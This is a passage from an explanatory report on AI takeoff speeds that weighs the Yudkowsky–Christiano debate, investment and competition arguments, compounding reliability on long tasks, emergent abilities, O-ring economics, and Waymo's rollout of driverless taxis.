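Experiments also suggest that apes' greatest disadvantage is in learning from others. In 2007 the psychologist Esther Herrmann and her colleagues gave the same tests to apes and two-year-old children. The chimpanzees did about as well as the children at tasks involving space, quantities, and cause and effect, but much worse at social tasks such as copying a solution. The children had spent two years among people, and the testers were human, so the comparison may exaggerate the inborn difference. *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains* (2026) likewise cautions against calling any species uniformly more intelligent than another.

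Individual ability still matters when a species has culture. In 2013, while setting out both sides of the argument, Yudkowsky imagined chimpanzees that could transfer skills directly between brains. They would probably never understand linear algebra, even after a million years. Humans needed both a capable brain and a way to preserve what it learned, so the credit can't be divided between them in fixed shares.

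Unlike early humans, language models are trained on a large part of what people have written, so they gain this knowledge before they can learn as well as a person does. If culture explains most of the human jump, such models should be useful well before they match human intelligence. GPT-4 fits this prediction, since people found uses for it even though it scored zero for on-the-spot reasoning and memory storage. Its usefulness fits Christiano's explanation equally well, because OpenAI was trying to build something useful.

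Pope argues that AI training has no equivalent of the waste that culture overcame. Developers usually train each new model from scratch, but training each one uses much more computing than training the one before. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, reusing all the computing spent on earlier models would add only about 11%. Pope still thinks a fast takeoff is possible, for example if AI systems start to do most AI research. But he expects a smaller relative jump than the one culture gave humans.

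What a model learns while working is a closer parallel to life before culture. When a model figures out how a company's software behaves, that lesson does not normally change the network or reach other copies of the model. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* accepts that language and science may not be thresholds for AI, which had some knowledge of both from the beginning, but suggests that better long-term memory could be one.

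How much AI systems would gain by pooling what they learn depends on how much of the benefit of sharing knowledge humans already get through culture. Yudkowsky suggested that people might be only 1% of the way past the threshold for sharing knowledge, since they can't copy a complete skill from one mind to another as AI systems might. He also raised the counterargument that going from no sharing to 1% could matter far more than going from 1% to 99%. In either case, AI systems would be building on existing human knowledge.

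### How much can one case show?

Humans are the only species known to have built a technological civilisation, and only a species that had made that jump could be asking about it. The fact that it happened is therefore weak evidence of how often it would happen. We also have no second case, in which culture appeared without a larger brain or the reverse, to help separate the competing explanations.

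Christiano pointed out that there is a limit to how far the human case should change a forecast. Suppose a forecaster thinks evolution had at least a one-in-three chance of producing the gap between apes and humans even if usefulness rises smoothly for anyone who aims at it. A sharp threshold in intelligence itself could at most make the gap certain, which is no more than three times as likely. The human case can therefore multiply the odds of such a threshold by at most three. A forecaster who began at 20% could go no higher than 43%, or 33% if they thought the smooth explanation had an even chance of producing the gap.

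## Will developers' incentives produce useful systems along the way?

AI developers try to build systems that people will pay for, whereas evolution never selected animals for their ability to do office work. The main argument for gradual usefulness rests on this difference. Christiano set it out in his 2018 essay on takeoff speeds and has defended it in several discussions since.

### Christiano's argument

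1. A slightly worse version of a thing is usually easier to build than the thing itself.
2. If many people want the thing and the worse version is almost as valuable, somebody will build the worse version first.
3. AI developers want their systems to be useful, so they will look for the most useful abilities early, even if these make a system slower or more expensive.
4. Before a very powerful AI system exists, a somewhat weaker one will therefore have already changed the world a great deal.

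Christiano states the first two steps as a general rule, and *MIRI Conversations: Technology Forecasting and Gradualism*, a summary of the 2021 debates, quotes the passage in full. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he says the rule has a great historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

A worse version here means one that performs less well or costs more, such as a boat with a slightly shorter range, not one that lacks an essential part.

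Without the third step, a valuable ability might go unnoticed for years. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares this to a company that forgets to set up a sales department. Its products keep improving, but it sells almost none of them. When the chief executive notices and hires some salespeople, sales jump from near zero to millions overnight. A company that cared about profit would not have made this mistake for long. Christiano thinks natural selection did not select for skill at science and technology, much as the company neglected sales, and that AI companies will not make the same mistake.

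Christiano applies the same reasoning to generality. He expects designers to add a general ability to learn as soon as it helps, so the first general systems would be weaker than people. He therefore expects generality to improve gradually, rather than early AI being like a person with a handicap that shrinks until one day the system can suddenly learn anything. In their debate (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky called the early arrival of weak general systems very plausible, but said this leaves open how long they would last before somebody gave the same design a hundred times as much computing power.

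### Half the money, six months earlier

Christiano also argues that investors would have reason to fund less powerful systems first. If someone can raise enough money to train an AI system that could take over the world, he says, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth spending half as much on one that could merely transform the world, and collecting six months of enormous profits.

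Suppose the full system costs $10 billion and would earn $100 billion a month. A half-price system costs $5 billion and has six months before the better one replaces it. To pay for itself, it has to earn about $830 million a month, less than 1% of what the full system would earn. So when the full system would earn this much, the earlier one can be worth building without being almost as good. The same reasoning applies to someone with $2.5 billion six months before that.

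The argument fails if the half-price system earns nothing, just as half of Fermi's pile would have earned nothing. Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed that a more primitive version should make plenty of money if there are no sharp steps in the technology, in what it can do, or in the world around it. Yudkowsky allowed that developers might sell a superhuman translator for the last six months before the catastrophe he expected. He didn't think the translator would double world output, and he thought it would make no difference to the catastrophe, but it would still be a useful intermediate system.

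### A gun worth a hundred ordinary ones

AI Impacts argues that investment can smooth out even a sharp payoff threshold. In its example, a gun becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets exceed 500 metres per second, and extra speed otherwise helps only slightly. Existing guns fire at 100 metres per second. Buyers would pay nearly a hundred times as much for a gun that passes the threshold, so manufacturers will make one even if it costs nearly a hundred times as much to produce. Bullet speed then jumps, but buyers get about the same value for their money as before.

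Suppose an army spends $10 million a year on guns and an ordinary gun costs $1,000. A 500 m/s gun would cost $200,000 at first, but better steel and machining reduce its price by 30% a year.

| Year | Cost of one 500 m/s gun | What the army buys | Value, in ordinary guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $200,000 | 10,000 ordinary guns | 10,000 |
| 1 | $140,000 | 10,000 ordinary guns | 10,000 |
| 2 | $98,000 | 102 fast guns | 10,200 |
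| 3 | $68,600 | 145 fast guns | 14,500 |
| 4 | $48,020 | 208 fast guns | 20,800 |

In year two, the speed of the army's guns rises fivefold but the value of its purchases rises by only 2%. After that, the value grows by more than 40% a year, whereas before it was not growing. Early investment has removed the jump, but the growth rate still changes abruptly. Christiano expects something similar in AI. If total output is the sum of a human part and a faster-growing AI part, growth will speed up noticeably around the point where the two parts are equal.

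Now suppose nobody notices the threshold until year ten, when a fast gun costs about $5,650. The army can then buy 1,769 of them, worth 176,900 ordinary guns, and the value of its purchases rises almost 18-fold in one year. Investment smooths out a threshold only if somebody crosses it as soon as doing so is worth the cost.

AI also differs from guns in that every fast gun is expensive to make, while an AI developer pays most of the cost of a new ability once, in research and training, and can then run many copies cheaply. A developer might spend nearly all its expected earnings on training, leaving its profit almost unchanged. But if competitors then pushed the price down towards the cost of running the system, customers could see a large jump in value.

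AI Impacts considers a similar worry, that a developer could suddenly run a huge number of copies of the first AGI. It compares this to a new audio player, which can spread quickly to many computers but only replaces a slightly worse player on each one. Easy copying can therefore enlarge an existing jump, but it is hard to see how it could create one. This is a good answer as long as a slightly worse AI system already exists, which Christiano's first two steps are supposed to guarantee.

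The gun argument is theoretical, and AI Impacts admits it does not know how well the evidence supports the argument. The only real example given is the shaky comparison between the costs of nuclear weapons and ordinary explosives.

### Seeing the threshold coming

Investment can smooth out a threshold only if developers know roughly where it is. Some thresholds are easy to see. Every AI company knows that a system slightly better than a human worker could be worth much more than one slightly worse. AI Impacts doubts that this threshold is sharp, though, because people vary in skill and how a machine compares with them depends on the task.

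Other thresholds might surprise everyone. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued later in the Yudkowsky and Christiano discussions that even a perfectly efficient market can't account for physical facts that nobody has discovered. Investors in 1930 could not have made the benefits of nuclear fission arrive gradually, because physicists did not discover fission until 1938.

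Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that if discoveries in many other fields very rarely have a large immediate effect, there is probably a reason, even if nobody knows what it is. He would start by giving AI about a 5% chance of being an exception. He would give a higher chance to a bomb based on entirely new physics, but he saw no comparable reason to do so for AI. Bensinger thought there was such a reason, because humans had already used their intelligence to take over the world.

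Yudkowsky doubted that investors would see far enough ahead even when the information was public. In Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, a follow-up discussion from September 2021, he pointed to the falls in financial markets over the troubles of Evergrande, a Chinese property company he had been reading about for several weeks. Financial markets have far more participants than the AI industry, and anyone can join them cheaply, so he asked why AI investors should do better. Christiano noted that the market had fallen 1.5% between Friday's close and Tuesday's opening, after drifting down 2.5% in the two weeks before. The earlier decline looks like a partial warning.

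### Competition, and what money can buy

Go programs show how progress can jump ahead of its trend when there isn't much competition. According to Christiano and colleagues, these programs improved by about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015, where a stone is a unit of playing strength based on the handicaps that stronger players give weaker ones. Christiano first put AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, about five or six years ahead of this trend. After going through the ratings again, he raised his estimate to about ten years, roughly AI Impacts' threshold for a discontinuity.

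Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had chosen in hindsight to measure Go strength in stones to make AlphaGo's jump look small. Christiano answered that his graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. He attributed the jump to extremely low investment in Go until a large laboratory took over from individual programmers. Similarly, he thought few people had worked on aeroplanes before the Wright brothers because an aeroplane had to become much better before it mattered.

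The difference between Yudkowsky and Christiano has been described as one of "innovation" versus "industry". Yudkowsky pictures AGI as an invention that a small group might make. Christiano thinks inventions start small and come to resemble industries as they grow, so by the time they have a large effect, many people are working on them and big surprises are rare.

The investor Peter Thiel uses the word "secrets" for important facts that few people know, and Yudkowsky expects AI to contain some big ones. According to *MIRI Conversations: Technology Forecasting and Gradualism*, Christiano thinks secrets exist but become rarer as an industry becomes more competitive.

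Competition makes little difference if extra money doesn't bring extra progress. Christiano holds that valuable technology generally takes a lot of work, and that larger rewards generally attract more people to do it. Yudkowsky accepted that things often take a lot of work, but pointed out that the argument also assumes that AGI will cost something like $100 billion, that several groups will spend $10 billion first, and that $10 billion will buy much of the benefit. He thought that adding core researchers to a team often stops helping after about 50. If so, a company with ten times the budget might not find a missing idea any sooner.

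Christiano treats the Manhattan Project as close to the limit of what is plausible. This very sudden advance came from the country that was already spending the most on weapons. By his estimate, the United States accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending at the time, but the project took only a couple of percent of the American total.

### Nineteen insights out of twenty

Yudkowsky's best-known objection is that an AI system with 19 of the 20 critical insights need not have 95% of the effect. Christiano answered that he had no strong view about how much technology earlier and later systems would share. He claims only that earlier systems will be able to do practically the same things. For example, if one system could improve itself to enormous power in a day, years earlier there would have been one that could do so in a month, and it would have got there first.

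Yudkowsky also imagined an AI system that works only after its builders learn about batch normalization, a technique that keeps the numbers inside a neural network within a steady range during training. Christiano agreed that this happens to individual projects all the time, but he did not expect it to happen to the best systems in the field, because their developers have already made the easy improvements.

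This is a good answer if other developers already know the twentieth insight. If nobody knows it, Christiano has to rely on his view that small ideas with large immediate effects are rare. Such ideas may well be rare, but a single one would be enough for Yudkowsky's argument.

### Bitcoin and Amazon

Yudkowsky asked for examples of commercial successes that were preceded by a weaker version that did nearly as well. He knew of no cryptocurrency that had used 95% of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and handled a tenth of its transactions. He also knew of no earlier company that had 95% of Amazon founder Jeff Bezos's ideas and is now worth a tenth as much as Amazon.

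Christiano replied that Bitcoin was small even compared with the AI of 2021. His more general answer is that new things start small and grow. Amazon fits this pattern. It sold about $148 million of goods in 1997, roughly a tenth of its 1999 sales, so the smaller predecessor of the 1999 company was Amazon itself.

Yudkowsky is right that having similar ideas does not bring a similar share of the market. Book Stacks Unlimited was selling books online before Amazon opened in 1995. Few people now remember it, but its customers could still buy books online. A company's value depends partly on whether it beats its rivals, so it is a poor measure of how useful the technology was before that company existed. Yudkowsky noted that when several companies compete, they may earn much less than the value they produce. He also accepted that whole industries, unlike single companies, sometimes make money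 before their greatest success.

Digital money was useful before Bitcoin too. In the mid-2000s people were sending around $2 billion a year through e-gold, an online payment system backed by gold. One company ran it, so it was not a cryptocurrency, and the American authorities could easily prosecute it. Yudkowsky cited e-gold as evidence for his next objection, that governments can keep a slightly better product off the market.

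### Regulation

Weaker AI systems might be capable of valuable work that regulation prevents them from doing. Yudkowsky argued that regulation accounts for most of the cost of aeroplanes and medical technology, and that building houses is often illegal, so an AI system that made any of these a little better would change little. He expected that whoever built the first extremely powerful system could also use the technology to make a true self-driving car, but that the world would end a few years before regulators approved the car.

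When Yudkowsky asked what AI could improve under such rules, Christiano listed factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment, power lines, computers and everything else that goes into a data centre. He thought some governments would refuse to let people build things, but that all of them were unlikely to. He also thought AI could earn a few hundred billion dollars a year just from what companies already spend on technology research.

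The evidence from software so far supports Christiano. OpenAI did not need a regulator's permission to release its chatbot, ChatGPT, in November 2022, and about 100 million people were using it two months later. Italy's data protection authority blocked it for about a month in 2023, but people in most other countries kept using it. Yudkowsky had partly allowed for this, since he named programming tools as a relatively unregulated business where he would expect any big jump in income. His objection is stronger for drugs, aircraft and buildings, where a better design still has to wait for approval.

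### Do the conditions hold in 2026?

Spending on AI is now far larger than when the two men argued. In 2021, Christiano estimated that about $10 billion a year went to AI research and development and about $100 billion to research on computer hardware. He expected the total to reach trillions before AI became extremely powerful. At the start of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $650 billion that year on buildings and equipment, mostly data centres and the chips inside them. That figure includes ordinary cloud computing and leaves out researchers' salaries, so it isn't directly comparable with his, but AI no longer attracts as little investment as computer Go did before DeepMind.

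Christiano said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if the industry went from spending $100 billion on research in its entire history to spending $1 trillion in a single year. Spending has risen quickly, but not by that much. The same four companies spent about $240 billion on buildings and equipment in 2024 and about $400 billion in 2025, so the total has been growing by 60 or 70% a year.

Developers have also built and sold a series of cheaper systems, much as the half-price argument predicts. OpenAI was already charging for access to GPT-3 in 2020, when training a model of that size cost several million dollars. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. But sales of the earlier systems did not fully fund the later ones. OpenAI lost billions of dollars in both 2024 and 2025, and investors covered the difference. This is consistent with Christiano's expectation that people would invest largely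 in the hope of future profit, but it makes companies' spending on AI poor evidence of how useful AI already is.

Rivals are close enough to copy most advances within months. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely available model trained to reason at length before it answers. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model that anyone could download. In late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models near the front, with Chinese developers some months behind. In the example of the two villages, a one-year lead gave one village all the island trade for that year, so a four-month lead would be worth a third as much.

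Competition has been less effective in the market for AI chips. In 2021 Christiano said that Nvidia, the leading maker, was selling its chips at about ten times their cost, and predicted that rivals would erode this markup. He bet that Nvidia's shares would do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI. Instead, Nvidia became the world's most valuable company, and in its 2025 financial year it still sold its products for about four times what they cost to make. Despite the enormous rewards, Google and other well-funded rivals that make competing chips did not remove Nvidia's lead in four years, much longer than the six months in Christiano's half-price argument.

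Foresight is the least certain of the three conditions. Developers can predict some things very well. Before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, it accurately forecast how well the model would predict text, using small models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the computing power. The company could therefore estimate what its spending would achieve on one technical measure, but not which jobs customers would trust the model to do.

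Decisions about when to release a model can also create jumps. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but didn't release it until March 2023, so the public received seven months of progress at once. Christiano expects jumps like this but thinks usefulness will otherwise increase smoothly. The jumps are small if rivals release comparable models in the meantime, and larger if every leading company holds back its best model.

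Competition and money favour Christiano's argument more than they did in 2021, at least for payoff thresholds that developers can see. Neither helps much with a threshold that nobody is looking for. Christiano's own forecast leaves room for this, since he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

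## When does a small gain in reliability bring a large gain in use?

An AI system can cross some payoff thresholds without any new insight, because small gains in per-step reliability multiply over a long task. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins the result. If the system gets each step right 95% of the time, and mistakes at different steps are independent, it will finish 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, of its tasks. At 99% per step it will finish 37%, and at 99.9% it will finish 90%. A test of single steps would show a gain of only about five percentage points between the worst system and the best, even though the best finishes about 150 times as many tasks.

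### How long a task can a system finish?

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this arithmetic in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to work out how long a task a system can complete. A system that gets each step right with probability p has an even chance of finishing a task of ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps.

| Mistakes per step | Task it finishes half the time | Chance of finishing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
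| 5% | 14 steps | 0.6% |
| 1% | 69 steps | 37% |
| 0.1% | 693 steps | 90% |
| 0.01% | 6,931 steps | 99% |

Cutting the error rate tenfold lets a system finish tasks about ten times longer with the same chance of success, so the length of task it can handle grows without a jump if errors fall at a steady rate. The jump appears only for tasks of a particular length. Suppose the error rate per step starts at 8% and halves every year. The chance of finishing a 100-step task rises from 0.02% to 1.7%, 13%, 37%, 61% and 78% over the next five years. A customer with 100-step tasks gets almost nothing in the first year and most of the benefit in the next three. But a customer with ten-step tasks could have had 43% of them done at the start, and one with 1,000-step tasks has to wait about three years longer. Across customers with tasks of many different lengths, the combined benefit rises gradually.

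The rate at which real systems make mistakes changes over the course of a task. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a list with a number for each of many common words. On every turn they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. Most of the models were almost always right on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best model that answered without reasoning first had the wrong total more than half the time. The researchers also planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, which showed that a model makes more mistakes when it can read its own earlier ones.

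Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem. Without writing out its reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not do four additions in a single turn. R1, the reasoning version, did more than 100, and GPT-5 did more than 2,100. Between DeepSeek-V3 and R1, the change of method therefore increased the length of task the model could complete at least 25-fold, far more than a small improvement in accuracy would normally bring. The task has no commercial value, since any spreadsheet can do it perfectly.

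### What checking changes

In most work, people can find mistakes and fix them. Suppose a checker examines each step of the system that gets 95% of steps right, catches nine in ten of its mistakes and makes it try again. The system then finishes 59% of 100-step tasks correctly instead of 0.6%, with about 5% more attempts. If the checker can examine only the finished product, the system has to do the whole task about 169 times on average to get it right once. Like Simon's watchmaker Hora, the system gains most when a mistake undoes only a small piece of work.

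In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model mistakes as lost time. A worker gives an AI system a sequence of steps, checks only the final result and asks again until it is right. If asking and checking take t minutes and the whole sequence succeeds with probability q, the worker spends t/q minutes on average.

Suppose a job has ten steps that each take a person ten minutes, and that asking an AI system to do a run of steps and checking the result takes eight minutes, however long the run is. The firm divides the steps in whichever way takes the least time.

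| AI success rate per step | Worker's time per job (minutes) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100 |
| 60% | 100 |
| 70% | 79 |
| 80% | 49 |
| 90% | 23 |
| 99% | 9 |

Below a success rate of about 63%, the AI system saves no time. Above it, each additional ten percentage points saves another 20 or 30 minutes until little remains to save. Demirer and colleagues suggest that a flat stretch like this helps explain why firms often gain little from a new technology at first. They also find that several steps can pass to the AI at once when it crosses a threshold. As with the army's fast guns, the way of working then changes abruptly, but the time saved only starts to grow faster.

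The model also explains why a firm might use AI for a step that it usually gets wrong. In one of the paper's examples, which has three steps, the AI succeeds at one step only 30% of the time. Taken alone, that step would take less time if a person did it. But the step before it is slow for a person to do or check. The whole sequence takes 15.6 units of time if the AI does all three steps, compared with 35.4 if a person does the first two.

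Demirer and colleagues looked for this pattern in records of how people use AI and found that the steps AI performs cluster together. A given step is also more likely to go to AI in workflows where AI performs the neighbouring steps. These findings support the idea that steps depend on each other, but they don't show how sharp the thresholds are.

### Were emergent abilities an effect of scoring?

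Multiplication also underlies a dispute about how language models improve. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On some tests, models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size, then did much better. If useful abilities usually appeared this way, a developer might turn a nearly useless model into a valuable one just by making it bigger.

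In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their argument, scores such as exact match, which give no credit for a nearly correct answer, jump sharply, while the probabilities a model assigns to each piece of text improve smoothly.

Suppose the answer to a sum has five digits and a model gets each digit right independently. Its exact-match score, the share of answers with every digit right, is 3% when its accuracy per digit is 50%, 17% at 70%, 59% at 90% and 95% at 99%. Schaeffer and his co-authors found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on one large collection of tests appeared under just two measures, exact match and a multiple-choice score that gives no partial credit.

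Later work found that some jumps remain when the scoring changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that some of the smoother measures can improve even when a model has learned nothing relevant. One of them, the Brier score, adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to each option. On questions with four options, a model that always puts 100% on the first has an average error of 1.5 if the right answers are evenly spread. A model that always puts 25% on each has an error of 0.75, half as large, although its answers give no more information about which option is right.

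The paper proposes comparing models by pre-training loss rather than size. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes the paper's conclusion that abilities appear at a tipping point in this loss, even under continuous measures. Loss is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a case in which two models predicted text equally well but differed dramatically in their abilities.

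The scoring explanation therefore accounts for many of the original cases but not all of them. It also has less bearing on usefulness than people sometimes assume, because customers often need an exact match. A bank transfer with nine of the ten digits in the account number correct goes to the wrong account. If a model's accuracy per digit is rising smoothly, its developer can predict when it will be good enough to make transfers, as Fermi could predict when his pile would become critical, but its transfers are worthless until then.

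### One bad seal

A job is also a series of steps, and failure at one can spoil the rest. In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch because a rubber seal called an O-ring failed. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named an economic model after the seal. In this model, production consists of many tasks, and the product has its full value only if workers complete all of them successfully (*O-Ring Theory*, an encyclopedia entry).

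If a product needs 20 tasks all done correctly, a firm whose workers each succeed 99% of the time gets 82% of its products right, while one whose workers succeed 95% of the time gets only 36% right. Output therefore rises steeply with skill, and Kremer showed that careful workers will tend to end up in the same firms, where their coworkers' mistakes are less likely to ruin their work.

*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* applies the model to everyday work. A restaurant can't employ a cook who follows only most of a recipe, and a band can't use a drummer who is only mostly on the beat. These are good examples, but jobs also include steps that matter much less, such as adding parsley to a finished dish.

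A machine that does nine of the ten tasks in an O-ring job produces nothing by itself, but it can still be useful if a person does the tenth. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) studies a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks and can spend more on the others when a machine takes one over.

Suppose a job has four tasks, the quality of each equals the hours the worker spends on it, and the value of the product is the four qualities multiplied together. In an eight-hour day, the worker spends two hours on each task and produces 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. A machine then takes over one task and does it half as well, with a quality of 1. The worker now has two hours and forty minutes for each of the other three, which raises the value of the product to about 19, even though the machine is much worse at its task than the worker was.

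Gans and Goldfarb find that this is why workers' income can rise under partial automation. They also find that automation may be worthwhile only when firms automate several tasks together, even if machines improve smoothly. The O-ring model therefore allows for both useful intermediate systems and sudden changes in how firms use them.

### Removing the last human

Suppose a product needs ten tasks done in order, so their times add up. Each task takes a person an hour, or a machine one minute once somebody has automated it.

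| Tasks automated | Minutes per product | Output compared with no automation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 1 |
| 1 | 541 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 305 | 2 |
| 8 | 128 | 4.7 |
| 9 | 69 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 60 |

Automating the first task raises output by 11%, automating the ninth nearly doubles it, and automating the tenth and last multiplies it almost sevenfold. The machine is no better at the last task than at the first, but once nine tasks are automated, the one a person still does takes 60 of the 69 minutes. The first nine steps together raise output 8.7-fold, so the intermediate stages are useful too.

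*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models the whole economy as a set of tasks that are "weak links", meaning that a lot of one can't easily make up for too little of another. In this model, even if every task but one had infinite output, total output would be no higher than the output of the remaining task.

They estimate that if American businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, 87% of productivity growth between then and 2023 would not have happened. Most of the gain comes after a business switches a task from workers to machines, because machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than workers at the same kind of task. The switch itself adds little, since a machine and a worker cost the same at that point.

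In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If the whole economy instead starts to behave like the computer industry, simulated incomes become infinite around 2060. Growth speeds up for decades beforehand, but incomes become infinite only when machines take over the last weak links. The figures are preliminary, and the history depends on asking ChatGPT which tasks firms automated and when, a method the two economists call heroic.

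*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* criticises the model for spreading innovation evenly over all tasks. If one task were holding up the whole economy, companies would have an enormous incentive to work on it. This is a strong reason to expect bottlenecks to disappear faster than in the simulation, though more money may not do much to shorten some of them, such as waiting for the results of a medical trial. The blog Cold Takes, which argues that AI could transform the world this century, accepts that automating almost everything might have far less effect than automating everything.

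Christiano doubts that removing the last human would cause a jump. In a passage he and Yudkowsky discussed in 2021, Christiano predicted that by the time people leave a process completely, they will only have been "modestly improving output". If one slow human step takes up most of a firm's time, the firm has a reason to skip that step early, even if the product suffers.

In the ten-task example, a fully automated line makes 6.9 times as many products as one with a person at the end. If we ignore material costs, the firm should drop the person once the machine-made product is worth more than 14.5% as much as the human-finished one. Switching at that point doesn't change the firm's total earnings, but they grow afterwards as the machine gets better at the tenth task.

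Yudkowsky answered that Christiano's account poorly described how cars replaced horses or how programs overtook people at Go. He is right that no one sold cars in which a horse still helped a little. But early cars were expensive and unreliable, and the number of horses in the United States kept growing until about 1915, three decades after the first petrol car. Chess fits Christiano's account better. In 2005, eight years after a computer beat the world champion, two amateurs working with three computers won a tournament open to any combination of people and machines. Go programs improved so quickly after 2015 that human advice would probably have helped them only briefly.

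Christiano's reply depends on customers accepting an inferior product for a while, but when a poor result could kill somebody, customers won't accept one and regulators won't allow it.

### Self-driving cars and the march of nines

In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Andrej Karpathy, who led computer vision for Tesla's driver-assistance system, described the slow progress of self-driving cars as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first nine. The developers still have to reach 99%, then 99.9%, and he thought each nine took the same amount of work. In his five years at Tesla, his team got through two or three. He recalled a perfect ride in one of Google's cars around 2014, about a decade before most people could take one.

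Human drivers in the United States have roughly one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles. A car that makes a dangerous mistake every ten miles needs nearly five more nines of reliability to match them, where each nine is a tenfold reduction in mistakes. If each nine takes two years, that will take more than nine years. The car would keep improving, but a taxi company could not remove any of its drivers during that time.

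The value of each gain in reliability depends on what happens after a mistake. Suppose software processes 10,000 invoices a year and a clerk can correct an error for $20. Going from 90% to 99% accuracy saves $18,000 a year, and going from 99% to 99.9% saves only another $1,800. When people can fix errors cheaply, the early gains are worth the most. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) likewise emphasises partial automation, since a firm can't always profitably automate a task that machines could do. Nobody is there to correct a driverless car's mistakes, so nearly all the value comes with the last few gains in reliability.

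A person behind the wheel can correct an automated car's mistakes, but may get worse at this as the car improves. Bainbridge (1983) warned in *Ironies of Automation* that automating an industrial process can add to the problems with its human operator, who has to take over when something unusual happens. In 2013 Google let employees supervise a system that drove on motorways. Some stopped paying attention and one fell asleep, so the company gave up on driver assistance and aimed for cars that needed no driver. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the person supervising it was looking at a phone.

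In *To automate or not to automate*, Young and Stanton describe a "cliff-edge" principle, under which designers of safety-critical systems should hold automation back until it can take over the task completely. Under that rule, a system could improve for years before anyone was allowed to use it. This is an unusually clear case where a more capable intermediate system can be less useful than a simpler one.

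Google's project became the company Waymo, which opened a fully driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Waymo gave about 10,000 rides a week in May 2023, 50,000 a year later and 250,000 in April 2025. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that it gave 1,528,823 rides in California alone in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. Its cars drove nearly half their miles there without a passenger.

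By then Waymo's service covered 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Herger (2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*) relays fleet figures from Bloomberg that add up to more than 3,600 cars, a third of them in San Francisco. In October Waymo announced that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could hail one (*From the road*, 2026). Removing the driver was a real threshold, but the company crossed it one city at a time, and use has grown over six years.

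Waymo's safety record so far is good. A 2025 study by its own researchers covered 56.7 million driverless miles and found about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on similar roads. Deaths are harder to compare, because American roads have only about one death for every 80 million miles. The cars still make some strange mistakes, and in late 2025 Waymo had to recall its software after cars in Texas drove past stopped school buses. Its rival Cruise lost its California permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the service the following year.

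People are still involved, since Waymo's cars can ask remote staff for advice. Suppose a driver and a remote worker each cost $25 an hour and the remote worker can help 20 cars. Replacing the driver with remote help saves $23.75 an hour per car, and removing the remote worker too would save only another $1.25. This fits Christiano's view of the last human. The large saving came earlier, when cars became able to stop safely and wait for advice instead of needing someone to grab the wheel within a second.

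### Were the partial systems useful?

Self-driving cars that still needed a safety driver were of little use to a taxi company. They required as much labour as ordinary taxis, plus expensive sensors, so Google's project produced almost no income for more than a decade. Investors paid for it because they expected the driverless version to be valuable, much as the American government had paid for the Manhattan Project.

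Private motorists got more out of partial automation. Millions of them have bought cars that keep their distance from the car in front and stay in their lane, which makes long drives less tiring. The evidence that these features prevent crashes is weak. Automatic emergency braking is a much simpler system that acts only when a collision is close. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, found that braking combined with a collision warning cuts the rate of front-to-rear crashes by about half. Emergency braking can be useful without most of the extra reliability that full self-driving needs, because it doesn't have to drive the car.

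## Have the measured abilities of AI systems grown smoothly?

If AI systems lacked one essential part, they should do badly on most tests for years, then improve on many at once when somebody added it. METR and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, have measured enough models to look for such a jump.

### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts. It has each model attempt every task six times.

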